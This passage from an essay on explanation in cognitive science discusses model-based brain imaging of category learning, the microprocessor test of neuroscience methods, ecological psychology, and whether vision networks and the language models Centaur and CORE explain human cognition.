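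Davis, Love and Preston (2012), in *Learning the Exception to the Rule*, used this method to compare ALCOVE with a rival model called SUSTAIN. ALCOVE stores every training example separately. SUSTAIN starts with as few stored items as possible, each of which can be an average of several examples, and adds a new one only when necessary. If a simple rule works, SUSTAIN needs only one average per category, but it stores an exception to the rule as a separate item.

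Over 240 trials, people in the scanner saw eight drawings of beetles 30 times each. Each time, they guessed which of two holes the beetle lived in and then found out the answer. A rule about one feature, such as thick legs for hole A, worked for six beetles, and the other two were exceptions. Davis and colleagues told people which feature mattered and encouraged them to memorise the exceptions.

SUSTAIN predicts that people will recognise the exceptions more strongly than the other beetles, because an exception matches its own stored item perfectly while the others only roughly match an average. It also predicts that this gap will widen as people learn, whereas ALCOVE predicts no gap. Both models predict that exceptions will cause larger errors and that errors will shrink with practice.

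Davis and colleagues looked for these variables in the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus and that surgeons partly removed from H.M.

| Hidden variable | Part of the trial | SUSTAIN | ALCOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition strength | The beetle is on the screen | Matching signals in the hippocampus and nearby cortex | No matching signal |
| Size of the error | The person learns the answer | Matching signals in the hippocampus and nearby cortex | Matching signals in similar places |

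When they swapped SUSTAIN's two variables, comparing recognition strength with the signal during feedback and error with the signal before it, the matches disappeared except at a very lenient statistical threshold. A simple comparison between exceptions and other beetles that ignored learning also showed no effect in this region, so the model helped them find something they would otherwise have missed.

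### How much the images decide

Povich concludes that SUSTAIN is closer than ALCOVE to being a how-actually model. More generally, he claims that researchers can use model-based imaging to choose between models that behavioural evidence supports equally well. If he is right, the method would do much to solve the problem that Townsend's parallel model posed for Sternberg's serial one.

The beetle study is a weaker example of this than it first appears. After the scan, people took a surprise test in which they saw two beetles and picked the one they had seen before. They were right 75 per cent of the time for exceptions but only 45 per cent for the other beetles, about what they would have scored by guessing. ALCOVE predicts equal recognition for both, so the behavioural results alone were evidence against it. Davis and colleagues also acknowledge that some other exemplar models, such as those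 that give each exemplar its own attention weights, make predictions "virtually indistinguishable" from SUSTAIN's. The images therefore support the idea that people store exceptions in a special way, but they don't show that people store averages of the rest.

The study was also small. Davis and colleagues report 22 participants and say they excluded seven more for not learning the exceptions well enough. But their statistical tests of behaviour have 14 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 15 people.

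Povich gives a better example, Mack, Preston and Love (2013), *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*. They compared an exemplar model with a prototype model, in which people store only the average member of each category, and found that brain activity during decisions fitted the exemplar model better. Later studies have complicated this result. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* reported signs of prototypes in the hippocampus and part of the prefrontal cortex. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* used abstract patterns and found evidence against prototypes in both regions, but signs of them in visual and parietal areas. It also found that one person can form both kinds of representation at once. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a recent study of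 autistic adolescents, searched the whole brain and found prototype signals in four areas and exemplar signals in one.

The findings come from different tasks and groups of people, so they need not conflict. But they make it hard to regard the exemplar as a part that researchers have located. They also suggest that whether people in general use exemplars or prototypes may be the wrong question.

A different imaging technique supports the model in which people recognise objects as arrangements of simple solids. It relies on a brain area usually responding less when it represents the same thing twice in a row. In 2006 Kenneth Hayworth and Irving Biederman showed people pairs of incomplete line drawings. In some pairs, each drawing had half the lines of every part of the object, so both drawings suggested the same parts. In others, each drawing had half the parts. An area involved in object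 recognition responded less to the second drawing only when the parts were the same, which suggests that it represents an object's parts rather than its individual lines or the object as a whole. Povich concedes that the model's infinitely fast links explain nothing, and regards them as a placeholder for whatever groups the features of a part together.

### From matching signals to mechanisms

In his later article, Povich is more cautious about model-based imaging. He writes that its results have all been correlational so far, and that a correlation is weak evidence that a brain area carries out a step in a model. To show that it does, researchers would have to activate or suppress the area and see whether the predicted change followed. In animals they can do this quite precisely, using light or drugs that act only on cells they have modified.

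In people, researchers mostly have to rely on weaker evidence. Bradley Love and Todd Gureckis found in 2007 that SUSTAIN could account for older adults' trouble with exceptions if they made it add new stored items less readily, a change they linked to age-related decline in the medial temporal lobe. *Complementary white matter networks support flexible concept learning*, a more recent study, measured the nerve fibres that connect brain regions. People who learned exceptions more accurately had higher values on a measure of fibre structure in several bundles, including the fornix, which carries signals from the hippocampus. Values in these bundles were not reliably related to how well people learned the rule-following items.

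Researchers can also replace the functional model with one that represents parts of the brain. *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding* (Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack, 2021) reports that people learn exceptions better if they first see several items that follow the rule. A computational model of the hippocampus showed the same effect. The hippocampal model is a how-possibly model of a mechanism. SUSTAIN by itself is not, because it does not specify any parts of the brain.

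Brain data can also improve a model's predictions. Povich describes a 2016 study in which Brandon Turner and colleagues tested a model of how people choose between rewards available at different times. The model predicted people's choices better with both fMRI and electrical recordings from the scalp than with either kind of data alone or with none. Psychologists therefore have a practical reason to use brain data, whatever they think about explanation, although better prediction is not by itself evidence of a mechanism.

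### Hommel's charge of renaming

Researchers can easily mistake finding where something happens for finding out how it happens. Hommel (2019), in *Pseudo-mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, complains that many so-called mechanisms only classify a phenomenon or locate it. For example, researchers explain why some things in a scene attract more attention than others by their "salience", but salience is just the power to attract attention. His example from neuroscience is the ability to work out what other people are thinking, which some researchers attribute to an area called the right temporoparietal junction. Anyone who accepts that thinking depends on the brain already knew that some part of the brain must be involved. They would want to know what the area receives, what it does with it and what it sends on.

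Hommel thinks mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same, have been similarly oversold as an explanation. If people can imitate what they see, something in the brain must connect seeing with doing. He calls the discovery of these cells a great achievement, but it does not explain how the brain turns the sight of an unfamiliar dance step into the right muscle commands.

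Hommel also criticises purely behavioural research. People respond more slowly to a signal if it comes soon after another one. Hundreds of studies have traced this delay to the stage at which a person selects a response. He says researchers then treated the matter as settled and did not try to explain why this stage is so easy to overload.

Hommel proposes that theories specify both the representations involved and the processes that operate on them. He counts a theory that does this as mechanistic, and he thinks a functional theory can do it as well as a neural one. ALCOVE would do rather well by this standard, although it names no physical parts. Hommel uses "mechanistic" more broadly than Craver does, but his complaint holds on either usage, because a box labelled "encoding" and a coloured patch on a brain scan can both fail to specify a mechanism.

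Model-based imaging partly answers the charge, because the model sets out the steps. SUSTAIN specifies how a beetle's features lead to a sense of recognition and then to a choice, so a matching signal in the hippocampus is evidence about a particular step. Povich adds that the signal does not show how the hippocampus carries out that step.

### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscientists can seldom check their methods against a known answer, because nobody can fully explain a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another group had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, which made it possible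 to simulate each one. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They studied only how each game started up, because the simulation was too slow to play them.

An engineer would explain the chip by describing a repeated cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The units that carry out these steps are made of simpler circuits, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether methods from neuroscience would lead anyone to this explanation.

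They first removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others, and some of these mattered for only one. The transistors that mattered only for Donkey Kong do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and probably matter in many other games, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specific to Donkey Kong.

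The other methods also found patterns that were real but not very informative:

- The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although none of the examples they examined was directly involved in producing that brightness.
- The average activity of small areas of the chip had rhythms much like those of brain areas. These were by-products of the computation.
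- A statistical test of which areas influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results. In at least one game it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but not the way the chip processes information.

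None of these methods recovered the cycle of instructions or the hierarchy of circuits. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data of the same kind would not help much without better ways of analysing it.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from chips in many ways, which limits the comparison. They studied the chip only while games were starting up, so it went through a narrow range of states, and the recordings would have missed many aspects of its computation. Starting a game also combines several operations. Removing transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They point out that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since hardly any task uses only one mental operation.

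The study's results are compatible with localisation, since the chip's registers and adding circuit have definite places that an engineer can point to. The removals went wrong because they divided the chip's work by game, which is not how the chip itself is divided. A neuroscientist who looks for the places responsible for "memory" or "attention" could go wrong in the same way.

The study also shows a limit of Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. A Donkey Kong transistor passes the test, because removing the transistor stops the game and running the game changes what the transistor does. That result is correct, since the transistor is part of what makes Donkey Kong run, but it does not show what the transistor contributes.

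Jonas and Kording did not try starting from a model of the computation. They write that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test, but that it is difficult to find the right one among so many. Someone who suspected that the chip contains an adding circuit could feed it pairs of numbers and look for the sums. This is a strong argument for using functional models to find mechanisms, even for people who deny that such models explain anything.

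### Starting from perceptual information

Golonka and Wilson doubt that psychologists' models are a good guide to the brain. Terms like "attention" and "memory" may describe regularities in behaviour without corresponding to any physical component. They prefer to build on the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who argued in 1979 that animals perceive their surroundings by picking up patterns in light, sound and other media.

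An animal has to act on things it is not touching. How a thrown rock will move, or whether a branch will hold, depends on masses and forces, but the eye receives only patterns of light that change over time. Golonka and Wilson call the world dynamic, because a full description of it includes mass, and the patterns kinematic, because length and time are enough to describe them.

A pattern can still be a reliable guide to a property it does not resemble. Specification is a one-to-one match between a pattern and a property of the world, such that the pattern occurs when the property is present and not otherwise. A pattern that specifies a property is information about it in Gibson's sense. David Lee gave a well-known example of the general idea in 1976. Suppose a ball of width s is coming straight towards someone's eye at a steady speed v from a distance d. The angle θ that it fills in her view,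 and the rate at which this angle grows, are approximately:

θ = s/d and dθ/dt = sv/d²

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives d/v, the time until the ball arrives. A ball 0.2 metres wide, 10 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second fills an angle of 0.02 radians, which grows by 0.01 radians per second, so the ratio is two seconds. A ball twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast produces the same angle and rate of growth, and also arrives in two seconds. The catcher can therefore time her catch without knowing the ball's size, distance or speed. The ratio is a good guide only when the ball's speed is steady.

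Golonka and Wilson cite a good deal of evidence that people use such patterns. When one surface passes behind another, its texture disappears gradually at the edge, and people see the surface as hidden, not as having ceased to exist. People who watch a film showing only points of light on a moving person's body can judge how heavy a load is or whether the person is trying to deceive them. The approach also predicts failures of perception. Two surfaces have no friction between them until they touch, so nothing in the light specifies how slippery a floor will be, and people judge slipperiness poorly before they step on the floor.

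An affordance is a property of an object that matters for action, such as being light enough to lift or low enough to step over. It depends on the actor as well as the object, since a step that suits an adult may be too high for a toddler. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether an affordance is a relation between the actor and the object. Golonka and Wilson treat it as a disposition of the object, like salt's disposition to dissolve.

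A task-specific device is the temporary arrangement of body parts with which a person performs a task. The body can move in far more ways than any task requires. Someone can reach for a cup with her elbow high or low, for example, so something has to narrow down the possibilities. Earlier theories held that the nervous system locks some joints together or chooses the movement that minimises some quantity, but they don't specify which joints or which quantity. Bingham proposed in 1988 that the demands of the task narrow down the possibilities. The person uses perceptual information about those demands to organise her limbs for as long as the task requires.

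Golonka and Wilson conclude that information is the grounding scale for explaining behaviour, as biochemistry is for fermentation. Their main reason is that information is an animal's only contact with distant things, so its behaviour has to depend on the form the information takes. This does not quite settle the scale, because the light that strikes a single cell in the eye is also a point of contact. The coordination experiments are more convincing, because people moved more steadily when the display showed an easier pattern, even though the task and the limbs were the same.

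The two approaches may be less opposed than they look. Povich reports that Bechtel classes Gibson's psychology as contextual explanation, which describes the surroundings and inputs on which a mechanism depends. On this view, neuroscience describes what is inside the mechanism. Golonka and Wilson would accept some of this. They admit that the ecological approach does not yet explain much about the brain, but argue that it can help neuroscientists by identifying what the nervous system has to connect. They also cite studies in which infants' brain activity preserved the timing of the visual pattern as they watched an object approach. In their models, however, information is a working component of the mechanism rather than part of its background.

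### Three obstacles to finding parts

Brain circuits that serve one capacity are also used in others, which the neuroscientist Michael Anderson calls neural reuse. In the beetle study, SUSTAIN's variables matched signals in the hippocampus, in prefrontal, parietal and visual areas, and in areas that neuroscientists associate with reward. Weiskopf regards reuse as a problem for mechanistic explanation. Povich replies that one part can belong to several mechanisms, and that this only makes the mechanisms harder to tell apart in practice. The chip supports him, since the same adding circuit can serve every game. But reuse does mean that researchers cannot infer which mental operation a person is performing just from seeing that an area is active.

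The opposite difficulty is degeneracy, in which different circuits produce the same capacity. In simulations of the stomach circuits of crabs and lobsters, for example, very different circuits produced almost the same rhythm. Degeneracy can occur within a species and even within one person, for instance after an injury. It is a particular problem for studies that average over people. Davis and colleagues fitted their models to the combined behaviour of all their participants, so they could have missed a minority who learned the beetles in some other way. One remedy is to study individuals separately, as Townsend did.

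Golonka and Wilson give the same reply to the problems of reuse and degeneracy. They compare both to the problem of having too many ways to move, and propose that information limits what the nervous system does as well as what the limbs do. They therefore think researchers should ask what a brain area contributes while a person uses particular information for a particular task. This is sensible advice about reuse, but it helps less with degeneracy, because the task determines only which arrangements would work. If several would, a researcher still has to find out which one a given person is using.

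The most serious obstacle is that parts may behave differently in isolation. If a brain area's activity depends on everything connected to it, a researcher who studies it alone will describe something that never happens in a working brain. Chemero and Silberstein argue for this sort of reason that cognitive systems cannot be usefully divided, and that models of whole networks should replace mechanisms. But these models often treat two regions as connected if their activity rises and falls together, and Kostic and Khalifa point out that it is unclear whether such connections track cognitive functions.

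Research on the body clock offers a better reply. When biologists separated neurons from the brain's clock, the neurons kept different times. The biologists kept studying them and traced much of the difference between isolated and connected neurons to the hormone VIP. Bingham likewise started with the movement of one limb and then worked out what changes when a person coordinates two. Researchers can therefore keep looking for parts even if a part behaves differently when connected to others, as long as they can find out what changes it. Where they cannot, the best they can do is intervene on the part while it remains in place.

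### Capacities beyond the reach of present information

The ecological approach is strongest when a person is responding to something in front of her. Golonka and Wilson's main evidence comes from walking, catching, watching other people move and coordinating rhythmic movements, and their one fully worked model is Bingham's. They do not offer a comparable model of recalling an event, checking a memorised list, forming the past tense of a verb or planning a journey.

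These capacities are difficult for the approach in principle. When a friend asks a woman in the evening what she had for lunch, nothing in the light or sound around her specifies a cheese sandwich. The question prompts her to answer, but her answer has to depend on something that has lasted in her since lunch. In 2018 Golonka and Wilson argued that neural activity caused by information could help people deal with things that are no longer present. To make this a mechanistic model of recall, they would have to explain what remains of that activity hours later and how the question revives it. Psychologists who speak of encoding, storage and retrieval have to answer the same questions.

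Language is a hard case for a different reason. The sound of the word "sandwich" is related to sandwiches by convention, not by a law of nature, so it does not specify them in the way that an expanding image specifies an approaching ball. In 2015, Golonka argued that people can use conventional patterns as information too. That would extend the approach to speech, but without the lawful match between pattern and property that made perceptual information seem like a firm starting point.

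## Artificial neural networks as models of human cognition

Whether an artificial neural network is a phenomenal, functional or mechanistic model depends on what its units and layers represent. Its many connected units vaguely resemble nerve cells, but this is only weak evidence that the model is mechanistic. The 1986 past-tense network, for example, reproduced some of children's errors, but nobody could identify the cells that its units stood for. Networks that recognise objects are also classified differently from networks that predict people's choices.

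### Networks that recognise objects

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that certain vision networks are mechanistic models of the ventral visual pathway, a series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. The pathway starts with V1, where many cells respond to edges, and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Researchers can work out an object's category, position and size from the activity of IT cells.

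The networks are convolutional, which means that each layer looks for the same small set of patterns at every place in the image and passes the results to the next layer. A single unit computes:

r = N(Σⱼ aⱼ rⱼ + b)

Here r is the unit's response, rⱼ are the responses of the units that feed into it, aⱼ are the strengths of the connections, and b is a constant. N is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose N is that function, b is zero, and a unit has two inputs with connection strengths of 2 and −1. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the response is 1. If the second input rises to 7, the sum is −1 and the response is zero.

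Artificial neural networks leave out ion channels, neurotransmitters and the timing of individual impulses. Cao and Yamins reply that neuroscientists who study vision usually leave these out too, recording how often a cell fires and describing it as adding up its inputs and responding if the total is high enough. An objection that this description is too crude for the network would also apply to much of experimental neuroscience.

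### The two conditions of 3M++

Cao and Yamins accept the 3M requirement that a model must map onto a mechanism, but they add two conditions and call the result 3M++.

One condition is that, given new images of the kind an animal sees, the model must produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A diagram with one box for V4 and another for IT fails because it cannot take a photograph as input and produce a response. The condition therefore limits how much detail a modeller can leave out.

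The other condition concerns how researchers match the model to a brain. No two monkeys have the same cells in IT, so a neuroscientist who wants to compare them cannot pair the cells off one by one. She can instead try to predict each cell in one monkey from a weighted sum of many cells in the other:

n(x) ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ mⱼ(x)

In this equation, n(x) is the response of a cell in the first monkey to image x, and mⱼ(x) are the responses of the second monkey's cells. Cao and Yamins propose that researchers should match a model to a brain in whatever way they need to match two brains of the same species. If a weighted sum is the right way to map one monkey's responses onto another's, it is also the right way to map a network's responses onto a monkey's, with the network's units in place of the second monkey's cells.

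The conditions exclude some very accurate models. A network with one enormous layer can provably approximate anything that a network with many layers computes, but it has no series of layers to match to a series of brain areas. Researchers also trained a seven-layer network to reproduce how a single nerve cell responds to its inputs. The network did this well, but its layers and connections corresponded to nothing inside the cell, so Cao and Yamins deny that it is a mechanistic model of the cell.

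### How researchers measure the fit

To measure a network's fit to the brain, researchers show a monkey a set of images and record from cells in one brain area. They run the same images through the network and record the response of every unit in one layer. They use some of the images to find the weights on the units that best predict each cell's response, and test the predictions on the rest. If a cell's weights are 0.5 for one unit and 2 for another, and a new image produces responses of 10 and 4 in these units, the predicted response is 0.5 × 10 + 2 × 4 = 13 impulses per second.

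The best-known results come from networks that researchers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, not to match brain activity. The last layers predicted cells in IT best, the middle layers predicted V4, and the early layers predicted V1. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues reported that their network's predictions for IT correlated at about 0.7 with the recordings, accounting for about half of the variance. A comparison model with perfect information about each object's category did worse. This is good evidence that the network shares more with IT than the ability to name objects.

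No model can be expected to predict the responses of a monkey's cells perfectly, since even another monkey's cells don't. Cao and Yamins put the correlation between monkeys at about 0.8 and conclude that the network explains about 87 per cent of the variance that it could explain. That seems too high, because dividing the network's correlation of 0.7 by 0.8 gives a corrected correlation of 0.875. The share of variance explained is the square of that, about 77 per cent. The 0.8 figure was also unpublished at the time.

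A test that uses a weighted sum is also quite easy to pass. Some regions of IT consist largely of cells that respond to faces. A network with very few face units could still predict those cells' responses if those units were weighted heavily enough. Cao and Yamins acknowledge this, and also that nobody had yet recorded enough cells to establish how one monkey's IT maps onto another's. Their networks also have no feedback connections, although the visual system has many.

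The layers of these networks stand for something in the brain, which makes the networks more mechanistic than ALCOVE or the working memory model. But the evidence for this correspondence is correlational, like most evidence from model-based brain imaging. One can remove units from a middle layer to predict the effects of an injury to V4, but the prediction may be wrong even if the network fits data from healthy monkeys well.

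### Good predictions from different processes

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues criticized the evidence for such networks. They objected that researchers mostly judge networks by how well they predict responses to large image sets, and rarely test them against findings from controlled psychology experiments. They argued that the networks of the time accounted for "almost no findings reported in psychology".

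In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture usually go together, so a system that recognises cats by their fur will usually agree with one that recognises them by their shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues separated the two with altered pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while a widely used network trained on photographs did so about 22 per cent of the time. The network would have agreed with people about most normal cats, but by relying mainly on texture rather than shape.

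Geirhos and his colleagues then retrained the network on pictures with misleading textures, and it chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time. The original result therefore counts against one trained network, not every network of that design. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly defend networks as a general framework that researchers can extend. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it also means that one network's success is not automatically evidence for the others.

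The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), a commentary on the attack, accepts that a successful model has to both predict observational data and explain the results of experiments that test particular hypotheses. In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and his colleagues noted wide agreement that psychology should help guide the building of better vision models.

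### Centaur

The dispute moved from vision to cognition in general in 2025, when *Nature* published *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues. The paper presents Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The team built it from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. They first wrote out 160 experiments as text, including the instructions, what each person saw and what they chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices in tasks such as gambling, remembering digits, learning categories and planning. They then trained the model further, or fine-tuned it, to predict the choices, keeping Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusting only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

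In one task, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Centaur receives the instructions, along with her choices and winnings so far, and assigns each machine a probability of being her next choice. Its score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the machine she chose, so lower scores are better.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the other 10 per cent. They compared it with Llama and with established cognitive models, most of which psychologists had designed for one kind of task. They also tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

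| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. The gap is moderate but very consistent, since Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model for comparison.

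The new tasks varied in how much they differed from the training tasks. The planning task only replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The new gambling task had three options, and the training had included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three. The logical reasoning task differed more, but Centaur's result on it is weaker than it looks. The questions came from a law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If these did too, giving every answer a probability of one fifth would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Fine-tuning improved on Llama's score, but this is hardly evidence that Centaur can predict how people reason.

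Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the planning task. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and much better than a cognitive model did. For scans of people reading sentences, the improvement over Llama was tiny and not statistically significant in any single layer.

### What Centaur gets wrong

In their reply, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues praise the collection of experiments but argue that nobody has tested the model severely, that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that prediction is not explanation. According to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers's team found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can recall about seven, and that it produced reaction times of one millisecond, which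 no person could achieve.

Digit recall is a particularly informative case because it was one of the tasks on which Centaur had outperformed a cognitive model. Centaur could predict people's answers on lists of the usual length. But it has access to the whole transcript at every step, so it can work without anything like a short-term store that fills up. The working memory model therefore gives a better answer about what would happen if the list were much longer.

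In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object more generally that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition. A theory of memory should rule something out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. If people's memories did behave that way, Centaur's training would presumably have produced a model that predicted it. Orr and colleagues also point out that the comparison with people is indirect, because participants never received the text that Centaur reads, and many of them saw pictures or had to respond quickly.

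Another criticism is that Centaur may not use instructions the way people do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which it had done best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction always to choose J, or deleted everything except the sequence of past choices. Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the past choices remained.

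Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. Their strongest evidence comes from the version with only past choices, which contains no information about the task. The instruction to choose J is harder to interpret, because the real participants never received it, and a model that ignored it would predict their choices better. Centaur also did best with the original text, so it makes some use of the context. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which tests language models on cognitive abilities, separately found that Centaur often failed to follow instructions.

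Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's makers did not respond to its questions about this study, but they have since published a relevant result. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on tasks from Psych-201, a new collection with more than 200,000 participants. Fine-tuning improved its predictions on tasks outside its training by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, so Centaur probably did not just memorise patterns specific to the first 160 experiments. The result does not rule out shortcuts that work in nearly every experiment, and repeating the last choice could easily be one.

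*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that language models much smaller than Centaur can also predict human behaviour. Fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters were trained on Centaur's data. Size did not limit their predictions for familiar experiments, though larger models did better on unfamiliar ones. The study concludes that such models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated".

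By the standards applied to other models, Centaur is a phenomenal model, though an unusually broad one. It can predict how people's behaviour would change if a task's wording, options or rewards changed, as long as the task is not too far from its training. It can't predict the effects of damage to a person's memory, because none of its parts represents memory. It also fails 3M++ because, although it runs, nobody has matched its layers to a series of brain areas, and predicting brain scans from its activity is not enough.

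A phenomenal model can still help researchers find a better functional one. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts had rated. Another language model produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and look at the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, where people followed the more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. The researchers then revised the rule so that people weigh both considerations. The resulting model fitted the choices about as well as Centaur and is easy to understand.

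### A network built from psychological principles

Two of Centaur's makers have since built a model that is much closer to traditional cognitive psychology. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) describe Centaur as a black box and present CORE, a network made of stacked memories. Each memory fades over time and stores only the difference between what happens and what it expected. Reduced to a single number, the rule is:

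new memory = α × old memory + β × (input − α × old memory)

Here α is the share of the old memory that the model keeps, and β is the learning rate. If the old memory is 6, the input is 10, α is 1 and β is 0.5, the new memory is 8. In the full model, the memory is a large table of associations, and α and β change with the context.

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 137 experiments in 62 studies. It predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of the studies, with about 100,000 times fewer parameters. But CORE had an advantage, because Centaur had been trained on the older and smaller collection. A fairer comparison is with a network of standard design that they fitted to the same choices, which CORE outperformed in all 62 studies.

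They also used CORE as a participant in simulated experiments, where it reproduced 50 of the 67 effects reported in the original studies. Several of its failures involved language or moral judgement, perhaps because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. It reproduced 22 effects with a single memory instead of a stack, and 42 without forgetting.

CORE is a functional model, since its elements stand for storing, forgetting and retrieving but not for particular parts of the brain. Researchers can therefore use it to answer some questions that they can't answer with Centaur, such as how choices would change if a person forgot more slowly. But Binz and Schulz's test of removing forgetting from CORE only shows how the model depends on forgetting, and people may differ. Some of the evidence that CORE's inner workings resemble human ones is also selective. Some theories of learning predict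 that the learning rate falls with experience, and Binz and Schulz illustrate such a fall with the one element out of 128 in which it was clearest, although the rate fell on average in 89 of them. A stronger test would be to change only CORE's forgetting rate and see whether its errors come to resemble those of people who forget unusually fast.
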